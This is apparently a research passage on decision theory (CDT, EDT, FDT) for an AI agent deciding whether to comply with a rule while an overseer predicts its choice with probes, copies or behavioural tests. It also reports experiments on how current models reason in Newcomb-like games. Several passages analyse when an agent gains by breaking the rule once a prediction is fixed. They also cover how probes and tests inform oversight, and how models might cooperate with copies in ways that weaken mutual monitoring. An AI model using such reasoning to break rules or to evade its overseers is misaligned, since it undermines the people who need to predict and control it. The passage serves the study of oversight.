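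Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but the sale gives an agent little reason to comply in the database job. In the sale, neither box is better in every situation, and Weatherson finds that causal theorists already disagree about what to do in such cases. Causal theorists can change their advice about the sale and keep the dominance argument. The objection matters more in practice for an AI agent that follows orthodox CDT, because anyone who can predict its choices even slightly better than chance could profit by making it such offers.

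## Functional decision theory and partial resemblance

An agent using EDT considers every correlation between its choice and its overseer's prediction, while an agent using CDT considers only what its choice causes. An agent using FDT considers only the part of the correlation that runs through its own decision procedure. A real overseer may predict partly by modelling the agent's reasoning and partly from other clues, so the right choice under FDT depends on how much of the overseer's success comes from each.

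### The rule and its graph

CDT picks the act with the highest E(U | do(A = a)), and EDT the act with the highest E(U | A = a). The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT is to pick the act with the highest

E(U | do(F(x) = a)).

Here x is what the agent has observed, and F(x) is the output of its decision procedure for x. The "do" operator now fixes the result of this calculation rather than a physical act.

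To apply the rule, an agent needs a graph of what depends on what. In a CDT agent's graph of the database job, the agent's predisposition affects both its act and the overseer's prediction. Fixing the act cuts its link to the predisposition, so the prediction stays as it was. An FDT agent puts F(x) in place of the predisposition:

- F(x) → act → payoff
- F(x) → prediction → permissions → payoff

Fixing F(x) at "comply" changes both the prediction and the act. In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from F(x) to smoking but not to cancer. EDT treats the two problems alike because it can use the same table of probabilities for both, with only the names changed.

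Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in these graphs subjunctive dependence, a notion that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also uses. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it, however far apart they are. Coincidental similarities don't create this dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* traces functional decision theory to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010.

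This gives FDT an answer to the dominance argument, which compares obeying the rule and breaking it while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

A case of blackmail separates FDT from EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't. Once the letter has arrived, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends it. FDT recommends refusing, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the owner's decision. The tickle defence doesn't help here, since an EDT agent would pay even with perfect self-knowledge.

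### A model of an imperfect overseer

Yudkowsky and Soares say that flaws in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without removing it. A simple calculation shows what that means for the database job. Suppose the overseer uses one of three methods, and the agent doesn't know which:

- With probability f, the overseer runs or faithfully models the agent's decision procedure.
- With probability c, the overseer relies on a trait that goes with the agent's choice but doesn't depend on its procedure, such as which of two sets of training data the developer used.
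- Otherwise, the overseer guesses.

If the first two methods are always right and the guess is unrelated to the agent, a compliant agent's chance of having the permissions is higher than a rule-breaker's by f + c, which is the informativeness.

EDT counts both f and c, so complying is better by (f + c)b − s, and EDT recommends it when f + c > s/b. An FDT agent imagines its procedure giving a different output while its training data stay the same. This changes only the first method's prediction, so complying is better by fb − s, and FDT recommends it when f > s/b. If the agent is sure that it is the original, CDT counts neither f nor c and never recommends complying.

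The table gives the advantage of complying in the database job for three overseers who guess by tossing a fair coin. These are calculations from the model, not measurements.

| Overseer | Predictions that are right | EDT | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 65%, c = 5% | 85% | +60 | +55 | −10 |
| f = 5%, c = 65% | 85% | +60 | −5 | −10 |
| f = 5%, c = 3% | 54% | −2 | −5 | −10 |

EDT and FDT disagree in the middle row. EDT favors complying, which it values at 85, over breaking the rule, which it values at 25. An FDT agent that thinks it equally likely to have come from either set of training data values complying at 52.5 and breaking the rule at 57.5, so it favors breaking the rule. The first two overseers are equally accurate, so an FDT agent that knows only their hit rates can't tell whether to comply.

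The middle row also needs a mixed population. Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider the lesion example so confused that they recommend abandoning it, point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody in the example would smoke, and smoking would no longer correlate with the lesion. Likewise, a trait can't correlate with the choice among agents that all choose alike. So c matters only if some agents comply, others don't, and the agent doesn't know which group it belongs to.

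### What counts as the same procedure

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that most ways of predicting people would contribute only to c. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might paint the transparent box the person's favourite colour. Neither method runs anything like the person's decision procedure. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuition for taking one was supposed to motivate the theory.

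In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski partly accepts this and doubts that FDT's supporters should want to take one box against such weak predictors. Demski also thinks that nationality might not be a pure case of c. For example, 10% of Scots might have grown up with a fairy tale that shaped how they choose. A Scot in that group who imagines choosing differently should perhaps imagine the whole group choosing differently, though 10% may be too few to change the prediction.

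MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice depends on a boundary between prediction and mere correlation. A physical process, like the lesion, might make people take one box and also cause money to be in it. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. But someone might instead look at the process, foresee the choice and put the money in. If FDT then recommends taking one box, its advice has changed only because the process now affects the money through an observer. One could also make the process more like a predictor in tiny steps, and at some step the advice would flip. MacAskill finds it very implausible that so small a physical difference could decide what is rational.

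Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that adding an observer changes nothing if what the observer sees doesn't depend on the decision. Vaniver and Demski added that a small difference can change any theory's advice. For example, a traveller who picks the cheaper of two hotels will switch if its price rises above the other's.

The hotel reply works if f changes gradually. Raising f from 9.9% to 10.1% reverses FDT's advice in the database job, but complying only goes from 0.1 worse than not complying to 0.1 better. But if a process either counts as the agent's procedure or doesn't, a tiny physical change could take f from 0 to 1, and complying would go from 10 worse to 90 better. A full answer to MacAskill therefore needs an account of partial resemblance.

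Demski and Garrabrant sketch what such an account might look like. An agent would treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", and its control over approximate models or similar agents would drop off sharply as the correlation weakened. They leave open how this would work. What the agent should do could depend on how sharp the drop is. Suppose the correlation between the agent and a model of it is 0.8. If f equals the correlation, complying is better by 70. If f equals the tenth power of the correlation, complying is better by less than 1, and with the twentieth power it is worse by about 9. These powers are only illustrations, but FDT does not yet provide a reason to choose one over another.

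MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which procedure a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Its internal workings don't determine whether it computes the negative of each sum or does exactly what an ordinary calculator does, for people who read the sign the other way round.

One commenter answered that a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" differs only in notation from a person who says "two boxes", and that we can tell from the decision problem which differences matter. Demski thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering, but agrees that there is still no satisfactory account of them. For AI agents, the doubt is weak when two runs use the same weights and software, but much stronger when a system only resembles the agent, as a probe or another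 model might.

### What would follow from a different output

An FDT agent has to imagine its procedure giving an output that it doesn't in fact give. If the procedure is deterministic, a different output is as impossible as a different answer to a sum. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz (2018) objects that there are no good models for supposing something impossible.

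In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply that the opaque box is both empty and full. Schwarz argues that the agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic that rules out what it is supposing. It is also unclear what else should change when an agent imagines its procedure complying on this job. If the procedure's outputs on other jobs should change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

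Demski and Garrabrant show how a simple program can go wrong in this way. The program must take either $5 or $10, and it first searches for proofs of what each choice would earn. Given enough time, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would earn nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid. Since the program doesn't take the $10, any statement of the form "if it takes the $10, then …" is true in standard logic. Adding a little uncertainty about the choice often doesn't fix the problem.

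Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians already reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although it may well be true. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow question, namely how a predictor's forecast would differ if the procedure's output did. But they admit that CDT is better supported, because researchers have methods for discovering causes by observation and experiment but no comparable method for discovering subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could, even in principle, find out what it needs to know.

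There are two ways to avoid impossible suppositions, but neither clearly separates f from c. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that complies in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. The agent would then have to decide whether being that kind of agent would also mean having had different training data. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT, which treats the agent's whole policy as evidence without first updating on the agent's observations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They think the two disagree only on problems of doubtful validity, such as the smoking lesion. But the overseer in the table's middle row poses a problem of that kind, and there updateless EDT would recommend complying.

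### When the agent already knows the prediction

MacAskill and Schwarz also reject some of FDT's advice outright. In MacAskill's example, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill them, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the person, predicted they would take the right box, and therefore put the bomb in the left one. She wrote the person a note saying so. FDT recommends the left box, because if the person's decision procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the better outcome when people are certain what each choice will bring.

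Demski replies that we should judge a policy by the odds before the prediction, not by the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. Someone who loses a bet at excellent odds was still right to make it. This defends the policy, but MacAskill was asking about the act. He thinks a causal theorist can say that the best kind of agent to be sometimes acts irrationally.

Schwarz's example is a person who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend refusing, because reliable blackmailers don't target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmail has already happened. A commenter objected that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case with a demand for $1,000 and a threatened loss of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average,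 less than the $1,000 demanded, so FDT recommends refusing. Once the error rate passes 0.1%, it recommends paying. Schwarz accepts that such thresholds exist, but replies that FDT would still recommend refusing to pay $1 to a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

The overseer in the database job keeps the prediction secret, so these objections don't apply to it directly. They would apply if the agent discovered that it had the permissions. FDT could then still recommend complying, even though the agent would be sure to lose 10 by doing so.

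Schwarz also suggests that designers could change what an agent values instead of how it chooses. A CDT agent that cares about others will cooperate with a twin, and a proud one will refuse blackmail. Similarly, a developer could train an agent to value following the rule for its own sake. If the agent valued this at more than 10, all three theories would recommend complying for any value of f.

### Exact copies, probes, tests and older versions

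An exact copy on the same input is the clearest case of a shared procedure, with f equal to 1. Random sampling can make two runs choose differently, but an FDT agent can treat its probability of complying as the output that both runs share. With one copy, it should always comply, even if it knows that agents like it have so far complied in exactly 90% of runs. An EDT agent that knew its own probability was 90% would break the rule. This kind of self-knowledge can make FDT recommend complying where EDT doesn't, and the model with f and c leaves it out.

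When the overseer uses a probe, FDT's recommendation depends on how much of the probe's informativeness comes from f, the agent's procedure. If the probe's AUROC is 0.90, FDT recommends complying in the database job when at least about a sixth of the informativeness comes from f. For the early probe for unauthorized actions, the share would have to be about nine-tenths, which seems unlikely because that probe appeared to detect the agent's beliefs about the rule.

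Even a probe that reads an early step of the agent's reasoning poses a problem for FDT. To imagine a different output, the agent could suppose that the early step came out differently, which changes the probe's reading, or that only the last step did, which leaves the reading the same. This choice determines f, and making it requires the missing theory of what would follow from a different output.

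A behavioural test gives the procedure a different input, and FDT's rule fixes the output for one input at a time. A test that the agent can recognize therefore contributes nothing to f, while a test that it can't tell from the real job effectively runs a copy of it. Between these extremes, the agent may notice differences that don't matter to its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who would rather skip the gym each week but wants to get fit. An FDT agent assumes that it will choose the same way every week unless something relevant changes, so it goes to the gym.

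The same reasoning applies to a record of earlier jobs. MacAskill lists knowledge of past behaviour among the methods that don't run the agent's procedure. That classification is more convincing for people, who change between one choice and the next, than for a model whose weights stay fixed. But if the record comes from other models, or the overseer looks only at the agent's version number, most of the evidence probably belongs to c.

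An older version of the model has different weights, so strictly speaking it computes a different function. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that calculators of different designs can carry out the same sum, so what matters is whether both versions make this particular choice by the same reasoning. If each compares the value of the permissions with the saving and complies because of the result, their agreement counts towards f. If the older version writes justifications out of habit, it would have done so whatever the newer version concluded, so their agreement counts towards c.

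An overseer could test for the difference by varying the payoffs. If both versions start breaking the rule at about the same ratio of saving to benefit, they probably share the relevant reasoning. If the older version complies at every ratio, it may predict the newer one well on most jobs without giving an FDT agent a reason to comply.

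## What each theory recommends at realistic accuracies

An agent that knows the payoffs, the hit rates and the overseer's method can work out what each theory recommends. The table below shows these recommendations for four kinds of overseer and three versions of the database job. The permissions are worth 100 in every version, but the justifications become more burdensome, so the benefit of skipping them rises from 10 to 50 to 90.

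### Four predictors and three sets of stakes

In every case, the overseer predicts in secret before the agent deliberates, the job has no later effects, and the agent knows that it isn't a copy. The agent also knows nothing about itself that would make the informativeness different for it. CDT therefore always recommends breaking the rule, which it rates better than complying by s. EDT recommends complying when the informativeness exceeds s/b. FDT recommends complying when f exceeds s/b, where f is the part of the evidence that comes through the agent's decision procedure.

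Each predictor needs some further assumptions:

- The probe has a balanced accuracy of 80%, slightly less than the early tool-call forecasts of Esakkiraja and colleagues imply. Half of its informativeness comes from an early stage of the agent's own reasoning. Nobody has measured this share, so the figure is only an illustration.
- The category predictor is Neal's, which is right about 77% of agents whichever way they choose. It sorts them by facts that don't depend on how they reason, so f is 0.
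- The copy is a single run that draws its words independently of the original, and the agent considers every compliance rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. FDT treats the rate itself as the output that both runs share. This makes f equal to 1, although a single choice is much weaker evidence.
- The last overseer knows only how often other models comply, and the agent knows this too.

| Predictor | Informativeness | f | s/b = 0.1 | s/b = 0.5 | s/b = 0.9 |
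|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.60 | 0.30 | CDT break, EDT comply, FDT comply | CDT break, EDT comply, FDT break | CDT break, EDT break, FDT break |
| Category predictor | 0.54 | 0 | CDT break, EDT comply, FDT break | CDT break, EDT comply, FDT break | CDT break, EDT break, FDT break |
| Copy | 0.33 | 1 | CDT break, EDT comply, FDT comply | CDT break, EDT break, FDT comply | CDT break, EDT break, FDT comply |
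| Base rate only | 0 | 0 | CDT break, EDT break, FDT break | CDT break, EDT break, FDT break | CDT break, EDT break, FDT break |

Under EDT, the size of the saving matters more here than the predictor's accuracy. Replacing the probe with the copy cuts the informativeness almost in half but changes EDT's recommendation in only one column. Raising the saving from 10 to 90 changes the recommendation for every predictor that does better than chance. A company that moved from the category method to the probe would change none of EDT's recommendations. If it used the copy, it could change one by shortening the justifications so that skipping them saves the agent 10 instead of 50.

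When the saving is 90, the overseer needs a balanced accuracy above 95%, which under the normal model takes an AUROC of about 0.99. None of the early forecasts of consequential choices came near that. The early probe for unauthorized actions would barely pass in the first column and would fail in the others. Some other results are also close. With the category predictor and a saving of 50, complying is better by 4, so EDT would no longer recommend it if the true informativeness were 0.49 instead of 0.54.

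FDT joins EDT in recommending compliance in only two cells, the probe and the copy when the saving is 10. With the category predictor, FDT always recommends the same choice as CDT. FDT's results for the probe depend heavily on how much of the probe's informativeness is assumed to come from the agent's reasoning. If that share were more than five-sixths, FDT would also recommend complying when the saving is 50.

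With the copy, FDT recommends complying even in cases where EDT doesn't. EDT evaluates a single choice, which depends partly on a random draw that the copy doesn't share. FDT sets a single compliance rate for both runs, and always complying is best as long as s is below 100.

CDT's results for the copy depend on the agent knowing that it is the original. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and wants the original to do well, CDT recommends complying at all three savings. For CDT to recommend this, the agent's credence that it is the copy must be at least 9%, 33% or 47%, depending on the saving.

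### An agent unsure which theory is right

Philosophers disagree about these theories, so an agent might reasonably be unsure which to follow. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) examines what follows if rational choice should take this uncertainty into account. One way to do so is to average an option's expected values under the different theories, weighting each by the agent's credence in that theory.

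Suppose the agent has credence e in EDT and 1 − e in CDT, and let I be the informativeness. EDT values complying at bI − s more than breaking the rule, and CDT values it at s less. The weighted difference is

e(bI − s) − (1 − e)s = ebI − s,

so the agent should comply when

e × I > s/b.

With the probe and a saving of 10, EDT favours complying by 50 and CDT favours breaking the rule by 10. An agent with 30% credence in EDT and 70% in CDT should comply, because the weighted difference is 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 = 8, even though it thinks CDT is more than twice as likely to be right. At this saving, the minimum credence in EDT needed to favour complying is about 17% with the probe, 19% with the category predictor and 30% with the copy. If the saving is 50, the agent needs 83% credence in EDT even with the probe. If the saving is 90, the agent should break the rule whatever its credence, because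 both theories recommend it.

An agent that also has credence g in FDT should comply when eI + gf > s/b. With the copy and a saving of 10, the agent should comply if its credence in FDT is above 10%, even if its credence in EDT is zero.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give several arguments for hedging in this way. In one case, the box that a person can always take is empty, which is like making the saving zero. CDT is then indifferent between the two choices, while EDT strongly favours taking one box. Someone with 90% credence in CDT loses nothing by CDT's standards if they take one box, so it seems clear they should. In another case, the box they can always take holds $980,000, the second box may hold $1 million, and the predictor is 99% accurate. EDT is then indifferent and CDT favours taking both, so even someone with 90% credence in EDT should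 clearly take both. Neither theory alone supports both verdicts, because each is indifferent in one of the two cases.

They also retell two examples from the 2016 paper. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses for certain, and the opaque box may hold another million doses and the gum. In both, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking two. Yet taking two boxes seems reckless in the first example, as does taking one in the second. In the first, taking both gains only some gum by CDT's standards. In a survey by MacAskill and several co-authors, people were likewise more willing to take one box when more was at stake for EDT.

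This sensitivity to stakes makes the popularity of one-boxing weaker evidence for EDT. With Newcomb's original sums and a 99% accurate predictor, a person who weighs the theories by expected value should take one box even if their credence in EDT is only slightly above 0.1%. They may therefore feel sure about the choice while having almost no confidence in EDT. MacAskill thinks such considerations strengthen the case for the causal approach.

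In practice, though, hedging can favour acting as EDT recommends. MacAskill and colleagues point out that an altruistic person's choice may be evidence about the choices of many similar people elsewhere. These correlations raise the stakes for EDT but not for CDT, because one person's choice doesn't cause the others'. AI agents could easily be in this position. Suppose 100 runs of one model work on separate databases, always choose alike, and each care about all the records. With the probe and a saving of 10, EDT now favours complying by 5,000, while CDT still favours breaking the rule by 10. A credence in EDT of just over 0.2% is then enough for hedging to favour complying. The same argument works for FDT if the runs share a decision procedure.

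### Objections to comparing value across theories

Adding up values from different theories requires a common scale. This is a serious problem in ethics, because someone torn between a theory that counts lives saved and one that forbids killing has no obvious way to tell how many saved lives equal one broken prohibition. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is easier in decision theory, because EDT and CDT assign the same values to outcomes and differ only in which probabilities they use. In the database job, both theories measure value in corrected records, so 50 under EDT and 10 under CDT are in the same unit.

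The comparison is harder if an agent has no stated goal and we have to infer its values from its preferences, because no single set of preferences fits both theories. For that case, MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem by James Joyce to construct a value function that the theories can share.

A critic might still say that this common scale is biased in EDT's favour. The worry comes from comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If welfare in a one-person world has the same value under both theories, then in a world of a billion people the stakes are a billion times higher under the total view, and someone hedging between the two will always follow it. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case where correlation lowers the stakes for EDT. A donor faces one box that holds $10,000 and another that may hold $20,000. The donor's evil twin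 faces boxes with half those sums, always makes the same choice, and gives the money to a cause that undoes the donor's good work. The twin reduces the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while the stakes for CDT remain $10,000.

Evil twins are a counterexample to the critic's claim that the scale must always favour EDT. But they are rare, and a company may well run thousands of copies of one model with the same goal. For such agents, correlation would nearly always raise the stakes for EDT, so the critic is right about the practical effect.

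An agent could also doubt the weighted formula, which is itself a theory about how to choose between theories. One rival is My Favourite Theory, the view that people should follow whichever theory they find most likely. Under this view, an agent with 30% credence in EDT and 70% in CDT would break the rule, however large the benefit of keeping it. To choose between My Favourite Theory and hedging, the agent needs a further theory, which it could also doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

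It is also unclear what kind of "ought" the formula expresses. Someone unsure about ethics can distinguish what is morally right from what is rational given their doubts. But the correct decision theory already determines what is rational, so the formula seems to give a second, competing answer to the same question. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people should hedge at all. An agent that uses the formula must therefore assume that hedging is right, though anyone who rejects hedging has to explain why someone with serious doubts about CDT should ignore them when the stakes are high.

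### Settling the policy before the prediction

The theories disagree less if the agent can choose its policy before the overseer predicts. Suppose it settles on complying or on breaking the rule, and the overseer then examines it. Its policy can now cause the prediction, and CDT counts that effect like any other. Let Δ be how much settling on compliance, instead of on breaking the rule, raises the chance of getting the permissions. The compliant policy brings bΔ more in expected benefit and costs s, so CDT recommends it when

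Δ > s/b.

This is EDT's condition with a causal effect in place of a correlation.

Sjölander reaches the same condition by asking which decision theory a policymaker should promote in a population, for example through education. If people have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the theory people follow may also affect what the predictor expects of them. EDT then gives a higher average payoff if Δ, the difference this makes to the prediction, exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Before training begins, an AI agent's developer is in much the same position as the policymaker, so even a developer who accepts CDT could have a causal reason to build an agent that complies.

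Δ can be much smaller than the informativeness. Sjölander contrasts a predictor who relies on age, sex and education with one who can also observe eye movements, body language and neural activity. Only the second can respond to a change in how someone makes decisions. The category predictor in the table is like the first. Its informativeness is 0.54, but Δ is 0 because an agent that settles on compliance stays in the same category. CDT and FDT still recommend breaking the rule, and EDT may still recommend complying. The theories converge only if the prediction responds to the policy.

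CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend complying at each of the three savings in the table if the overseer makes the copy after the agent has settled its policy, and the copy inherits that policy. An agent that will always comply then gets 100, while one that will always break the rule gets s.

### Why the agent may depart from its policy

Once the overseer has made the prediction, the agent's policy can no longer change it. Complying then only lowers a CDT agent's payoff by 10, so if the agent reconsiders, it breaks the rule. If the overseer looked only at the earlier plan, the agent finishes with 110. But a good overseer would foresee the change of mind and withhold the permissions, and the agent would finish with 10.

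In a similar problem described by Derek Parfit, a driver who reads people well offers to take a traveller stranded in a desert to town in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT does too, because the traveller already knows that the rescue succeeded. The driver foresees that a traveller who follows either theory won't pay, and leaves them in the desert.

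An EDT agent might abandon its plan in the database job too. If the overseer measured only the policy the agent had settled on, and the agent remembers that policy, then breaking the rule later is no evidence of an unfavourable prediction. If the overseer instead ran a copy of the agent through the whole first half of the job, the copy could change its mind at the same point, so an agent that breaks the rule has some reason to think its copy did too.

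MacDermott and colleagues treat whether an agent should be updateless as a separate question from whether its reasoning should be causal, evidential or functional. Each of the three theories has an updateless version and an "updateful" version, which chooses based on what the agent has observed, so there are six theories in all. An updateless agent has no reason to revise its policy just because it learns that the overseer has finished predicting.

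### What a binding commitment needs

A CDT agent that expects to change its mind has reason to commit itself in advance. The commitment must be in place before the overseer predicts, and it must still hold when the agent chooses. The overseer must also be able to detect it well enough for Δ to exceed s/b. The agent could make the rule impossible to break, for instance with a filter that rejects any correction without a justification, or it could attach a penalty for breaking the rule that is larger than the saving. If Δ is 0.6 and the saving is 10, a CDT agent should be willing to give up as much as 50 for such a commitment before the prediction, but nothing afterward.

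A written promise would not bind the agent to its plan. The agent could write itself a note before the prediction and read it during the job, but CDT would then recommend ignoring it. Fixed weights don't bind the agent either, because the same weights can produce the plan before the prediction and a change of mind afterwards. Training might instead give the agent a lasting disposition to carry out its plans, and an overseer might detect that disposition with tests or a probe.

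The filter is easier to verify because the overseer can inspect it without understanding the agent's reasoning. But an overseer who can see that the filter will enforce the rule has almost nothing left to predict. They can grant the permissions because the filter is there, which gives the agent an ordinary causal reason to accept the filter.

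## What current AI models choose and what training teaches them

Developers don't normally build language models to follow a particular decision theory, so researchers have to measure how models choose in Newcomb-like problems. They have had models play games against similar players and asked models which options and theories they favour. None of these experiments used a real overseer who had already predicted the model's choice, and the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt.

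### Choices at different levels of similarity

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It is a Newcomb-like problem if the players tend to choose alike. The other player's cooperation corresponds to the permissions in the database job, and defecting corresponds to breaking the rule.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of this game and gave each model a score for how similar it was to the other player. They varied the score from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, didn't explain where it came from, and sampled each model ten times at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

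| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply from none to full |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from none to full over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

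The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. That is roughly what EDT recommends, but the exact switching point depends on what the score means. The results that Kundu and colleagues report fit a game in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose the score X is the probability that the other player makes the same choice. There are then two ways to fill in what happens otherwise:

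- If the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%.
- If the other player otherwise does the opposite, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 3 − 2X, so cooperating is better above 75%.

With scores in steps of ten, a model would switch at 60% under the first reading and at 80% under the second. The observed range therefore fits evidential reasoning, although ten samples per score are too few to locate each model's switching point precisely. The second reading treats the other player like an overseer with equal hit rates, for which EDT requires 75% accuracy when the saving is worth half the benefit.

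The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each chain of thought for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing the model's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for both players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, more of the reasoning appealed to the idea that similar players will reach the same decision, up to 96% of it in some cases. The researchers also read examples themselves and found that models usually adopted the first of the two readings above. GPT 5.4 mini instead tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, even at 100% similarity, as a CDT agent would.

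Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with a fairly similar player but defected against an identical one, a combination that none of the theories recommends. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the similarity score, its cooperation instead rose steadily with the score and stayed high from 60% upward.

Kundu and colleagues describe the common pattern with an equilibrium in which each player assumes that if they change strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. If b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, where each player treats the other's choice as fixed. If b is 1, the players in effect choose together. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above one half. With more reasoning effort, models' choices came closer to what this equilibrium predicts. The researchers offer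 it as a description of behaviour and don't argue that it is rational, because a causal theorist would reject it at any value of b.

### Scores that carry no information

A similarity score gives an evidential reasoner a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about the other player's choice in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models check that it is. They told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including questions about Newcomb-like problems, moral dilemmas, a personality test and a survey of everyday interests. Two of the sources were sequences of random die rolls and coin tosses.

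The source of the similarity score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that the random sequences were irrelevant, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to other scores. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the researchers told them about a similarity score but said it was currently unavailable. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference rather than similarity.

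These models may therefore have learned to associate talk of similarity with cooperation, without working out whether it is evidence. If an agent complies because its prompt mentions an accurate predictor, an overseer might get the same compliance by inventing one, at least until the agent learned to check. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents.

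Real similarity scores can also be misleading. The researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on four benchmarks, and had the models judge their own similarity to others. The scores were between 62% and 99%, except for agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where the models' answers often differed. GPT 5.4 mini defects whatever the score, so a partner that cooperated with it because of a high score would get nothing.

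When the models played each other using similarity scores based on their actual agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. The average rose to 1.62 when they judged similarity themselves, after seeing each other's answers and explanations for the same questions. They saw enough resemblance in the explanations to cooperate, although their answers differed.

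Like overall accuracy, agreement on a questionnaire can be high just because almost every model gives the same answers.

### Which theory models endorse

DTBench, the largest test of models' views on decision theory, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The test has 407 questions that measure capability, such as working out what CDT recommends in a particular case. These have correct answers, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether the model thinks a person should take one box, and have no agreed answer. A model's answer may match EDT, CDT, both or neither.

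Models that score higher on the capability questions tend to reject CDT more often on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all developers and hardly changes without Anthropic's models. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

This doesn't show that understanding decision theory leads models to reject CDT. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the attitudes just as well, so the cause could be anything that changed from one model to the next, including the training text. Another possibility is that all models lean towards EDT equally and stronger ones are just better at working out which answer it supports. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model's general capability still predicted its attitude to a scenario after researchers controlled for how well it understood that scenario.

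Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same relationship between capability and agreement with EDT. Both also increased when Anthropic let a model reason for longer. The company tracks these attitudes because models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. That could make it harder to use such models to monitor each other, but also easier for other agents to cooperate with them.

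DTBench labels answers as agreeing with EDT or CDT but has no label for FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. Anthropic therefore suggests that the trend may be towards FDT rather than EDT. No expert had checked what FDT recommends on these questions, so the counts depend on whether the model applied the theory correctly.

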